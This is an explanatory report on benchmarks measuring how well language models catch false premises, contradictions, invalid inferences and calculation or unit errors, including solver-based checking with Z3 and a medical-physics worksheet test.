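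Some models catch a bad premise more often when it is obvious nonsense. Arena describes BullshitBench as a set of 100 nonsensical questions about subjects such as medicine and finance. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until late 2025, when Anthropic's models began to object to more than 70% of them. Arena attributes the difference to training choices because larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably produce it.

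A model that objects more often doesn't necessarily judge premises better. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested a prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to challenge premises. The model disputed 74% of false premises but also 57% of sound questions, and once denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen 2.5 7B disputed 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its objections didn't help distinguish between them. Both models are small, but in the database test the much larger Qwen3.5-397B accepted only 0.5% of the original questions as valid after being told that they were flawed.

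The original questions have no flaw, so the instruction that asserts one partly tests whether models defer to the user. The milder warning is closer to what a sensible checking prompt would say. With that warning, 80% of flags were correct, but half the test questions were flawed. If only 5% were, the average rates at which models flagged flawed and original questions imply that about 17% of flags would be correct.

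Models differ widely in how they respond to that warning. DeepSeek V3.2 detected 89.8% of the flawed questions but accepted only 43.7% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 70.6% and accepted 99.0%, which makes it far more useful when most questions are sound.

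## How well do checks catch contradictions and invalid inferences?

Reasoning models now locate mistakes in short puzzle solutions much more reliably than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they do less well on mathematics. In a 2026 test, four inexpensive models flagged about 70% of the steps that contradicted another step or stated something false. They also wrongly flagged 14–30% of the correct steps.

### Contradictions and steps that don't follow

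"All three keys are in the drawer" and "The drawer holds two keys" strictly contradict each other if they describe the same drawer at the same moment and the model withdraws neither. An inference can be invalid without such a conflict. For example, "Every key in the drawer is brass. This key is brass, so it came from the drawer" is invalid because the key could have come from a shop. A checker has to compare passages that may be far apart to find a contradiction, but it has to think of a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails to find an invalid inference.

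Models often disagree with people about which texts contain a contradiction. *Beyond Correctness* compared five judge models' labels with human labels on 2,500 final responses from models that work with images. The judges' F1 scores were 56.1–62.5% for contradictions, compared with 81.6–88.2% for needless repetition. One judge, Hy3, found 69.8% of the contradictions, but only 48.8% of its contradiction flags were correct. Scores for "performative reasoning", a category that includes evidence that doesn't support the conclusion, were no better overall, ranging from 41.8% to 64.5%.

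The design probably lowers these scores somewhat. Three judge models had already disagreed about roughly 30% of the responses, so hard cases are over-represented. The labelling rules also count a contradiction inside leaked working only as leaked working, so a judge that calls it a contradiction loses points.

### Fallacies in single steps

Hong and colleagues tested single inferences in 2023 with the FALLACIES dataset. It covers 232 types of fallacy, with ten fallacious and ten correct steps for each, or 4,640 steps in total. Of these types, 24 are formal fallacies, which fail because of their structure, like the inference about the brass key. The other 208 are informal, which fail because of their content. In one example, someone walks ten miles home in the rain after their horse's stirrups break, and concludes that the shop should replace the stirrups for free.

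GPT-4 drafted the fallacious steps from reference-book definitions, and human experts corrected the drafts. The experts then wrote a valid version of each step by changing as little as possible. In the stirrup example, they replaced the detail about the wet walk with one saying that the stirrups were under warranty. The models judged each step separately, answering yes or no to whether it was correct, so guessing would score 50%.

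| Model | Formal | Informal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-14B | 74.7% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.3% | 88.2% | 80.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 69.8% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 63.9% | 73.0% | 68.4% |

Most models did worse on formal fallacies, probably because a formal fallacy and its valid counterpart can use almost the same words. GPT-4's lead over the next three models comes entirely from that category. The overall score gives formal fallacies half the weight even though they are only a tenth of the fallacy types, so it exaggerates GPT-4's lead on the collection as a whole.

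These conditions make checking easy, because each step states its premises and conclusion and contains only one inference. Even so, a model that judges 87.7% of steps correctly would judge every step of a ten-step chain correctly only about 27% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

Hong and colleagues also gave the models definitions of the fallacies and found no apparent improvement. In the moral-reasoning study, however, definitions more than doubled the share of omissions that models found. These results need not conflict. When a model is asked only whether reasoning contains an error, it can reasonably treat a missing step as acceptable, and a definition makes clear that the omission counts. An invalid inference is an error by any standard, so a definition helps less.

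That can't be the full explanation, because the same definitions helped models find contradictions, which are plainly errors too. Another difference is that a definition can direct a model's search through a long chain, while a single step with labelled premises leaves nothing to search for. The models were also more than two years apart, and the older ones may have been worse at applying a definition.

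An older study of whole answers, *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023), supports the idea that naming errors can help. It had models explain their answers to short pronoun puzzles. In one, a cleaner gets mad at a farmer "because she brought lots of dirt". The model wrote that the farmer brought the dirt, then concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

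One study's definition of self-contradictory reasoning includes real contradictions, but also correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer and wrong reasoning followed by a correct answer. By this definition, 32% of GPT-3.5's answers and 10% of Claude 3 Opus's were self-contradictory on 50 puzzles from one dataset, when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-4 detected such answers best when its prompt named more specific faults, such as missing evidence or assuming the conclusion. This raised its F1 score 10–15 points above two other methods, to 52.2%. People scored only 66.7%, which suggests that the category itself is hard to apply.

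### Finding the first mistake in a chain

BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset that Tyen and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model can locate an error in a whole chain of reasoning. It contains 2,186 chains that PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking swapped objects, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing nested brackets. Labels mark the first mistake in each chain, if it has one. People labelled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly on the labels. Not all of the mistakes are contradictions or invalid inferences. In one chain, for example, the model correctly puts "phone" before "ponderosa" but then drops "hypochlorite" from the list.

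GPT-4's overall score depended on the prompt. When it read the whole chain of reasoning and gave only an answer, it located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 39.8% of chains. It scored 52.9% when it judged each step with a yes or no, and 43.4% when it wrote out some reasoning about each step. Compared with a yes or no alone, written reasoning raised its score on the swapped objects task from 65.3% to 90.7% but lowered its score on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%.

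PaLM 2 could correct some of its mistakes when given their locations, so Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. That obstacle has since become much smaller. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata reran the test on models trained to reason at length before answering (*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*). The table gives their results for three of these models alongside GPT-4's original scores.

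| Task | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, best of three prompts | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Swapped objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

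The 2026 paper compares its models only with GPT-4's whole-chain scores, which makes the progress look larger than it was. On swapped objects, GPT-4 with its best prompt was already close to o3. The gains on arithmetic and brackets are large by either comparison. GPT-4 also had three worked examples in its prompt, while the reasoning models had none.

Comparing two versions of one model gives a better idea of what training for long reasoning contributes. Qwen3-30B-A3B's "thinking" version scored 50.8% on word sorting, compared with 2.8% for its ordinary version, and 76.8% on logical deduction, compared with 57.2%. On arithmetic and swapped objects, the two versions scored within a point of each other.

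Scores on arithmetic may have reached the limit of what the test can measure. Six models from three developers scored between 90.3% and 91.4%, which suggests that most of them lost points on the same few chains. Models could still improve a lot on word sorting, even though it requires no specialist knowledge.

### Faults inserted while a model is reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether models recover from a bad step while still solving a problem. They used 326 logic problems that all nine of their open models had solved. They cut off each model's reasoning about 30% of the way through, added a wrong step written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and let the original model continue. In some runs, they added up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The table shows how often five of the models still reached the right answer.

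| Model | 1 wrong step | 3 wrong steps | 5 wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

The inserted errors barely affected the larger models' performance. But these rates measure recovery rather than detection, because a model can reach the right answer by ignoring the inserted step or solving the problem another way. The researchers also deleted everything after the insertion, which made the task easier in one respect than checking a finished chain, where later steps can rely on the error and make it look established.

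Some of the inserted steps may not have been wrong. The paper illustrates the method with a puzzle in which putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. Its example of a wrong step is that 500 plus the number equals 12 less than nine times the number, which correctly describes the puzzle and leads to the right answer, 64. Harmless insertions like this one would make models look more robust than they are.

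The chains contain signs that models detect bad steps. After an insertion, models more often wrote remarks such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about earlier reasoning. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the chain so far, that share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. This is consistent with doubt helping models recover, although the paraphrase also changed other parts of the chain. When the researchers added "Wait" after a wrong step, the share of problems that models usually solved rose by less than one percentage point, perhaps because most models were already recovering without it.

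### Nine kinds of planted fault

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows how contradictions compare with other faults in multi-step mathematics, which neither FALLACIES nor BIG-Bench Mistake does. To build the benchmark, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain specific kinds of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable.

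The benchmark is mainly for process reward models, which score each step of a solution and which developers use in training. Song and colleagues also tested ordinary language models with a checking prompt. The table gives scores for people and three of these models.

| Category | What the solution contains | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | An unnecessary step | 80.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 68.5 |
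| Circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 81.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Counterfactual | A statement that conflicts with established facts | 84.8 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Step contradiction | A step that conflicts with another step | 85.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 71.3 |
| Domain inconsistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here | 81.3 | 70.7 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| Overconfidence | A false statement made with high confidence | 86.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
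| Missing prerequisite | A gap where a needed condition should be | 81.6 | 62.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement that looks right | 82.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| Multiple solutions | A correct alternative solution | 96.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Each of these figures combines an F1 score for finding correct steps with one for finding wrong steps, so it is not a detection rate. Random labels score about 50 overall. GPT-4o flagged 58.2% of the wrong steps and 17.1% of the correct ones, while Gemini flagged 49.8% and 11.0%, respectively.

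The models scored about as well on contradictions as on other false statements, and 6 to 11 points higher than on missing prerequisites. In moral reasoning, models also found contradictions more often than omissions. Small differences between the categories are unreliable, especially for o1-mini, which the researchers tested on only 394 solutions in total.

The near-perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence of a model's judgement, because these solutions contain no errors. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on them, even though it was no better than guessing overall.

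The categories also overlap. Song and colleagues define domain inconsistency and overconfidence as special types of counterfactual error. Their definition of a step contradiction requires only that two steps conflict, and doesn't explicitly exclude a step that the model later withdraws. They have no category for a conclusion that merely doesn't follow from its premises. The closest category is a missing prerequisite, since adding a premise can often make an invalid inference valid.

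In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 600 of these solutions and reported results for three groups of categories. "Soundness" covers contradictions, counterfactuals, domain inconsistency and overconfidence. "Simplicity" covers redundancy and circular logic, and "sensitivity" covers missing prerequisites, deception and multiple solutions. Each table cell gives the share of faulty steps that the model flagged, followed by the share of correct steps it flagged.

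| Model | Soundness | Simplicity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 72% / 14% | 54% / 22% | 48% / 9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% / 30% | 52% / 30% | 49% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% / 14% | 39% / 13% | 48% / 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% / 15% | 65% / 27% | 48% / 13% |

The soundness results are the most relevant to contradictions, but they group contradictions with three kinds of false statement, so they include no separate detection rate for contradictions. GPT-5.4-nano found no more soundness faults than o4-mini and raised twice as many false alarms.

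Across all three groups, the four models flagged 51–61% of faulty steps, which is no clear improvement on GPT-4o's 58.2%. The comparison is rough because the newer test gives the groups equal weight, whereas about half of the original benchmark falls under soundness. The four models are also cheap, so the strongest models of 2026 may do considerably better. Still, the large gains on BIG-Bench Mistake don't carry over to every kind of chain or every reasoning model.

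When Ling and colleagues added the correct final answer to the prompt, the results changed significantly in only one of 12 comparisons, and that change was tiny. The models' difficulty therefore didn't come only from being unable to solve the problem. A correct answer can show that a solution is wrong without showing which step caused the error.

### Handing the logic to a solver

Programs called solvers can check some inferences exactly. Z3, a widely used solver, takes a set of formal statements and searches for values that make them all true at once. The set is satisfiable if such values exist, and unsatisfiable if Z3 proves that none do.

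This gives a precise test for both faults. Call the premises *P* and the conclusion *C*:

- *C* follows from *P* if "*P* and not *C*" is unsatisfiable, meaning that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.
- *C* contradicts *P* if "*P* and *C*" is unsatisfiable, meaning that they can't all be true together.

Suppose the tank problem has three premises: the tank starts with 240 litres, 180 litres drain out, and the amount remaining, *R*, is the difference between the two.

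| Conclusion | Can it be true, given the premises? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 60 | Yes | No | It follows |
| *R* = 0 | No | Yes | It contradicts the premises |
| The 10% loss takes 4.5 minutes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

A checker that tests only whether the statements are compatible will catch "the tank is empty" but miss the claim about 4.5 minutes. To catch an invalid inference, it has to test whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If they could, the solver can also supply values that make them so, which shows why the inference fails.

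If the premises contradict each other, a solver will accept any conclusion. No values make all the premises true, so "*P* and not *C*" is unsatisfiable whatever *C* is. From the premises *R* = 60 and *R* = 0, for example, a solver will confirm that the tank ends with 54 litres and also that it ends with 500. A careful checker therefore tests whether the premises are compatible before testing what follows from them.

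Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built this kind of check into ReasonDiag, a tool that helps people find errors in long reasoning chains. It works in four stages:

1. **Sort the sentences.** A model splits the chain into sentences, labels what each one does, and sets aside those with nothing to verify, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. **Build a premise tree.** A model links each remaining sentence to the earlier ones that it relies on, using the method from PARC.
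3. **Check the facts.** A separate tool searches the web for evidence on factual claims.
4. **Check the logic.** A model translates each conclusion and its premises into formal statements, another model call turns these into code, and Z3 tests them.

The fact check and the logic check catch different errors. In one example, the task is to find how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The reasoning chain gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, so a solver has no basis for rejecting it. Only the fact check can reveal that the telescope was launched in 1990.

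It isn't entirely clear which test the tool gives Z3. According to the paper, any small leap or unstated assumption produces an unsatisfiable result. But the standard test for whether a conclusion follows would return satisfiable for a leap, because the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Checking only whether the premises and conclusion are compatible wouldn't catch leaps. This could be a slip in the description, but anyone rebuilding the tool would need to find out which test it uses.

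Within its limits, a solver such as Z3 is more dependable than a model's opinion. If the solver proves that a conclusion follows from the formal premises, it does follow, however odd it looks. But the proof doesn't show that the premises are true, that the formal statements mean what the original sentences meant, or that the step helps to answer the question.

Mistranslation is the most serious of these problems, because it can turn a wrong step into a valid proof. In the tank problem, the 10% loss applies to what is left after draining. Suppose the model that translates the question writes the loss as 10% of 240, which is 24 litres. Z3 will then confirm the wrong answer of 36 litres, since 240 − 180 − 24 = 36, and reject the correct answer of 54. A translator can also hide an error by formalising a corrected version of the step instead of the step as written.

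Even when the translation is accurate, ordinary reasoning can raise false alarms because people leave out obvious premises, such as that nobody refills the tank. Unless the translation includes them, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because they want the tool to miss as few errors as possible, and they leave the final decision to the user.

The evaluation of ReasonDiag shows how many false alarms can result. Annotators labeled sentences in 13 long chains, and 1,171 of those sentences contained something to verify. The evaluation compared ReasonDiag against GPT-5 with two ordinary checking prompts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

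| Method | Errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5, prompt from BIG-Bench Mistake | 65.8% | 43.2% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5, adapted DeltaBench prompt | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% |

ReasonDiag found the most errors, but more than two thirds of its flags were wrong, and a plain yes-or-no prompt had a better F1 score. The low precision can't all be attributed to the solver, because the scores combine its flags with factual-error flags, which the tool raises when its web search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence for a claim. Even the ranking of the top two methods is uncertain, because the test used only 13 chains.

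## How well do checks catch errors in calculation, symbols and units?

The best models now catch nearly every planted error in arithmetic or units, and they rarely flag correct work. Weaker models also catch most of these errors, but they more often miss an omitted factor, because the rest of the calculation is still consistent.

### What a consistency check can catch

A consistency check on symbols and units has three parts. The checker records what each symbol stands for and confirms that its meaning doesn't change, which would catch the error in the earlier solution that used *V* for the full tank and then for what was left. The checker also compares the dimensions on the two sides of each equation and confirms that each conversion happens exactly once.

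A dimension is the kind of thing a quantity measures, such as time or volume, whereas a unit is a fixed amount of it, such as a minute or a litre. Comparing dimensions is enough to reject "240 litres − 45 minutes". It isn't enough to reject the tank chain that multiplied 4 litres a minute by 0.75 hours and got 3 litres, because a volume per time multiplied by a time does give a volume. The checker has to carry the units through as well:

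4 L/min × 0.75 h = 3 L·h/min = 3 × 60 L = 180 L.

The hours and minutes don't cancel until the chain converts one into the other. Converting 0.75 hours back into 45 minutes, or the rate into 240 litres an hour, gives 180 litres. Converting both gives 240 × 45 = 10,800, and the leftover units show that error too.

Counting conversions is harder when some of them are hidden. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) describes a radiotherapy accident in which staff manually applied a distance correction that the planning system had already applied. Patients received less radiation than prescribed. Each use of the correction was reasonable by itself, so a checker would have needed to know what the software had already done.

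A units check also can't catch the omission of a factor that has no units. Radiotherapy machines measure out radiation in monitor units (MU), and a physicist works out how many will deliver the prescribed dose. Suppose a hospital has calibrated its machine at a depth of *d* = 1.5 cm below a surface 100 cm from the radiation source. The calibration point is therefore 101.5 cm from the source. The point to be treated is only 100 cm away, and radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so each MU delivers more dose there by a factor of

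((100 + *d*)/100)² = (101.5/100)² ≈ 1.030.

The centimetres cancel, which leaves a pure number. Nusrat gives a worksheet for this case that omits the factor. It divides a dose of 180 centigrays (cGy) by 0.5678 cGy per MU and gets 317.0 MU. With the factor, the machine delivers about 0.585 cGy per MU, and the answer is 307.7 MU. Both versions divide cGy by cGy per MU and give an answer in MU. The faulty version uses each symbol consistently and its arithmetic is right, but its result is 3.0% too high. A checker can notice the missing distance correction only if it knows the calculation needs one.

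Models make this kind of error in their own work. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes several models' answers to a problem about the lifetime of a decaying particle. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it and then confirmed that its units were right. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reached lifetimes four times too long, with a coefficient of 32 where the correct formula has 8. o3 had used μ where it should have used 2μ, in a term that the formula squares. Gemini's units check would have passed all three answers.

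### How common are these errors?

Unit errors seem rare in models' answers to the exam-style problems that researchers use to test them. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025, updated 2026) tested 11 models, some released in 2026, on engineering problems. Three experts then read each of 137 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b.

| Main error | Readings | Share |
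|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 261 | 63.5% |
| Formula or principle | 73 | 17.8% |
| Setup or assumption | 37 | 9.0% |
| No error | 21 | 5.1% |
| Sign or direction | 11 | 2.7% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1.7% |
| Unit | 1 | 0.2% |

The experts gave each answer one label, the first that applied in a list running from hallucination to calculation. Units come before calculation in that list, so the large calculation total shouldn't include answers with unit errors. But an answer with both a wrong formula and a unit error would count only as a formula error.

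The sample may also have missed some unit errors. The scoring program accepts a number that matches the right answer after a standard conversion, such as metres to millimetres, so an answer that was wrong by exactly that factor could have passed. Probably few did, because experts agreed with the program in 160 of 166 readings of answers it had marked correct.

Calculation slips made up 88% of the readings for easy problems but 57% for advanced ones, while wrong formulas and principles rose from 3% to 28%. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B wrote these answers without extended reasoning. Both made far fewer errors with it, so the table probably overstates how many slips they make when they use it.

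CMPhysBench is harder, and the models tested on it are older. It has 520 questions, mostly at graduate level, on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The best model's accuracy was about 29%. GPT-4o labeled the types of error in wrong answers from 17 models. Of its 6,476 labels, 58% were misused concepts and 26% were mathematical or logical errors. Only 93 (1.4%) were inconsistent notation, and 49 (0.8%) were errors in units or dimensions.

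These labels are weaker evidence than the experts' readings. GPT-4o's scores for answers had a correlation of only 0.56 with human experts' scores, so its diagnoses may be unreliable too. The category for inconsistent notation, which the paper describes as the misuse of variables or units, overlaps with the unit category. The counts for o3-mini and o4-mini are identical in seven of the eight categories, which looks like a copying mistake, though correcting it would barely change the totals.

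Despite their differences, both studies suggest that a check confined to units would find few errors in this kind of work. A missing factor usually counts as a different kind of error. GPT-4o, for instance, classed the error in o3's particle lifetime as mathematical.

### Checking a colleague's calculation

MedPhysBench tests whether models can find such errors when they are present. A program generates problems in medical physics, such as calibrating a radiation beam or designing a shielding wall, and computes the answers from published protocols. From the same numbers it creates three separate tasks:

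- **Calculation:** the model solves the problem itself.
- **Worksheet check:** the model reads a colleague's numbered steps, decides whether they are correct and names the first wrong one.
- **Result check:** the model sees the inputs and the colleague's final number, but none of the working.

Half of the worksheets and results are correct. The other half each contain one planted error, and all later steps follow from it. The "colleague" is the program, so the results measure how well models check someone else's work rather than their own reasoning.

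Nusrat tested 12 models in October 2026 without giving them tools such as code execution. Most did 600 calculations and 300 checks of each kind. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, marked with an asterisk, did half as many because of their cost. The cells for checks show the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Own calculations correct | Worksheet check | Result check |
|---|---|---|---|
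| GPT-6 Astra* | 100.0% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7% | 99% / 2% | 99% / 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5% | 90% / 3% | 95% / 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | 90.0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0% | 95% / 42% | 92% / 36% |
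| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7% | 83% / 5% | 97% / 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8% | 96% / 67% | 90% / 85% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5% | 82% / 5% | 96% / 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 69% / 61% | 95% / 71% |

The top four models in the table and Claude Fable 5.1 combined high detection with few false alarms in both formats. Fable's calculation score understates its ability, because a content filter blocked 15 of its 300 answers and another 11 stopped almost as soon as they began. It got 98.5% of the answers it completed right.

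Mistral Large 3 flagged 96% of the faulty worksheets, but this means little because it also flagged two thirds of the correct ones. It named the first wrong step in only 65% of the faulty worksheets, compared with at least 98% for the five best checkers.

The 150 errors planted in the worksheets were of four kinds: omitted factors, wrong formulas or quantities, unit slips such as treating days as hours, and arithmetic slips such as swapped digits. The next table shows how many of each kind four models detected. None of the models flagged more than about 5% of the correct worksheets.

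| Planted error | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted factor (44) | 44 | 33 | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong formula or quantity (58) | 57 | 55 | 42 | 43 |
| Unit slip (14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Arithmetic slip (34) | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 |

Even the weakest of these models caught nearly every unit and arithmetic slip, but GPT-6 Luna and the two gpt-oss models missed 20–25% of the omitted factors. Omissions were also the hardest type of error to find in moral reasoning. The test included only 14 unit slips, and a slip such as treating days as hours changes a number by a factor of 24, so the test provides little evidence about how well models catch subtle unit errors.

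Most of the other planted errors were large too. Of the 150, 85% changed the final result by at least 5%, and more than half changed it by over 20%. A rule that flags results outside the usual range for that kind of problem, without doing any calculation, would have caught 37% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Only 22 errors changed the result by less than 5%. In worksheets, GPT-6 Luna caught 64% of these and 93% of the errors that changed the result by more than 20%. Even GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted two worksheets that used a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of the 22 °C the protocol requires. This error changes the calibration by 0.68% and leaves the units correct. Both models rejected the same two calculations when they saw only the result.

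An AI coding assistant helped write the code that computes the reference answers, and no medical physicist has reviewed those answers yet. After the test, Nusrat found that the hardest shielding problems departed from the official guidance on one point and left another open. Accepting the affected answers would have raised six models' calculation scores but not changed how the models grouped in the comparison.

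### Does it help to hide the working?

A result check makes the model redo the calculation, much as SelfCheck does for single steps, so the colleague's working can't mislead it. GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of the 44 omitted factors when given the worksheets, but none when given only the results. This may be because a tidy worksheet draws attention to the steps it contains, while redoing the calculation requires the model to work out which steps are needed.

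The disadvantage is that the model's own mistakes cause false alarms. Without the working, gpt-oss-20b flagged 39% of correct calculations and gpt-oss-120b flagged 25%, both up from 5%. Nusrat compared the models' false-alarm rates with those of a simple rule that flags the colleague's number whenever it differs from the model's own answer. For five of the seven weaker checkers, the two rates were almost the same.

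In result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 false alarms between them, each with a wrong "correction". Acting on these alarms would have replaced correct results with wrong ones. Half of the calculations in the test contained an error. Errors are rare in a clinic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms there.

Seven of the result checks were also unfair. The colleague had reported a correct value for a different quantity, such as the MU for the whole course of treatment instead of one session, and the prompt didn't name the quantity. Without these items, the five best checkers each detected at least 99.3% of the errors from the result alone.

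A matching result doesn't prove that the method was right. GPT-6 Luna got seven of the 20 hardest beam calibrations within tolerance, but four of those seven contained two errors that nearly cancelled out. One formula was for the wrong kind of beam and made the dose slightly too low, while a mistake in another made it too high. A check of the result alone would pass all four answers, but the errors might not cancel if someone reused either formula for a different beam.

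### The missing distance correction

The main test included only one result check with the distance correction missing, and four of the ten models given it missed the error. Nusrat therefore built a separate test around this omission. It used 20 treatment problems, each with a calculation task, a faulty and a correct worksheet, and a faulty and a correct result. Omitting the correction made the answers 3.0–6.5% too high. The faulty worksheets left the correction factor out of the formula and skipped the step that computes it, but every number followed correctly from the steps shown.

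The table gives counts out of 20 for the six models in this test.

| Model | Own calculations correct | Faulty worksheets rejected | Faulty results rejected | Correct worksheets rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
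| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 18 |

GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, yet it accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that left it out. It could evidently do the calculation but often missed the omission when checking someone else's. This fits the main test, where it was weakest on omitted factors.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the distance correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. It also accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets, and in five of those cases it said that this kind of treatment needs no distance correction. That is true of machines calibrated at the treatment distance, but these problems specify a different calibration. When Sonnet saw only the results, this misconception led it to accept all 20 wrong results and reject 19 of the 20 correct ones. For each result it rejected, it proposed the number without the correction.

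Sonnet's failure seems specific to this correction, since it caught all 44 omitted factors in the main worksheet test. More reasoning helped only a little. Sonnet solved one of 20 equivalent calculations in the main test at its default setting and six of 20 at high effort.

Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right and rejected every faulty worksheet. But it accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results and rejected 6 of the correct ones, five of them because it had recalculated the MU without the correction. It therefore calculated less reliably when checking a colleague's number than when solving the problem itself.

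The effect of hiding the working therefore depends on the model. Opus did better with the worksheet, while Luna caught more errors without it but also raised seven false alarms. gpt-oss-120b caught 12 errors when shown only the results, but this isn't evidence of skill, because it also rejected 18 of the 20 correct results.

Every correct worksheet had 11 steps and every faulty one had 10, which makes the acceptances more surprising. A model saw only one worksheet at a time, so it could use this clue only if it knew which steps the calculation needed.

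Nusrat chose this error after seeing models miss it, so the counts don't measure how often checks fail in general, but they show that a good overall score can hide nearly complete failure on one routine calculation.

### Checks done by software

A program can check the arithmetic in a response without understanding the problem. Gull and colleagues wrote a program that finds each calculation in a response, recomputes it from the printed numbers and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding of the recomputed value. An expert reviewed 189 of its flags and confirmed 171, or 90%.

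Depending on the model, the program flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, which means that many calculation errors don't affect the final result. The rates differ partly because some models show more arithmetic than others. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate and showed about ten calculations per response, three times as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the lowest rate.

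The program's flags are dependable, but it misses most errors. In 300 responses that experts had labelled step by step, it found only 32% of the wrong steps. It can't flag "4 × 0.75 = 3" in the tank problem, because the multiplication is correct. The researchers also inserted 60 misstated rules into responses with correct answers, and the program found none.

Language models found some of those misstated rules, but they were much better at finding arithmetic errors. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro each read single steps, some with planted errors. They found 43–52 of the 60 arithmetic errors (72–87%), but only 13–37% of the misstated rules. None of them flagged a step that the researchers had left unchanged.

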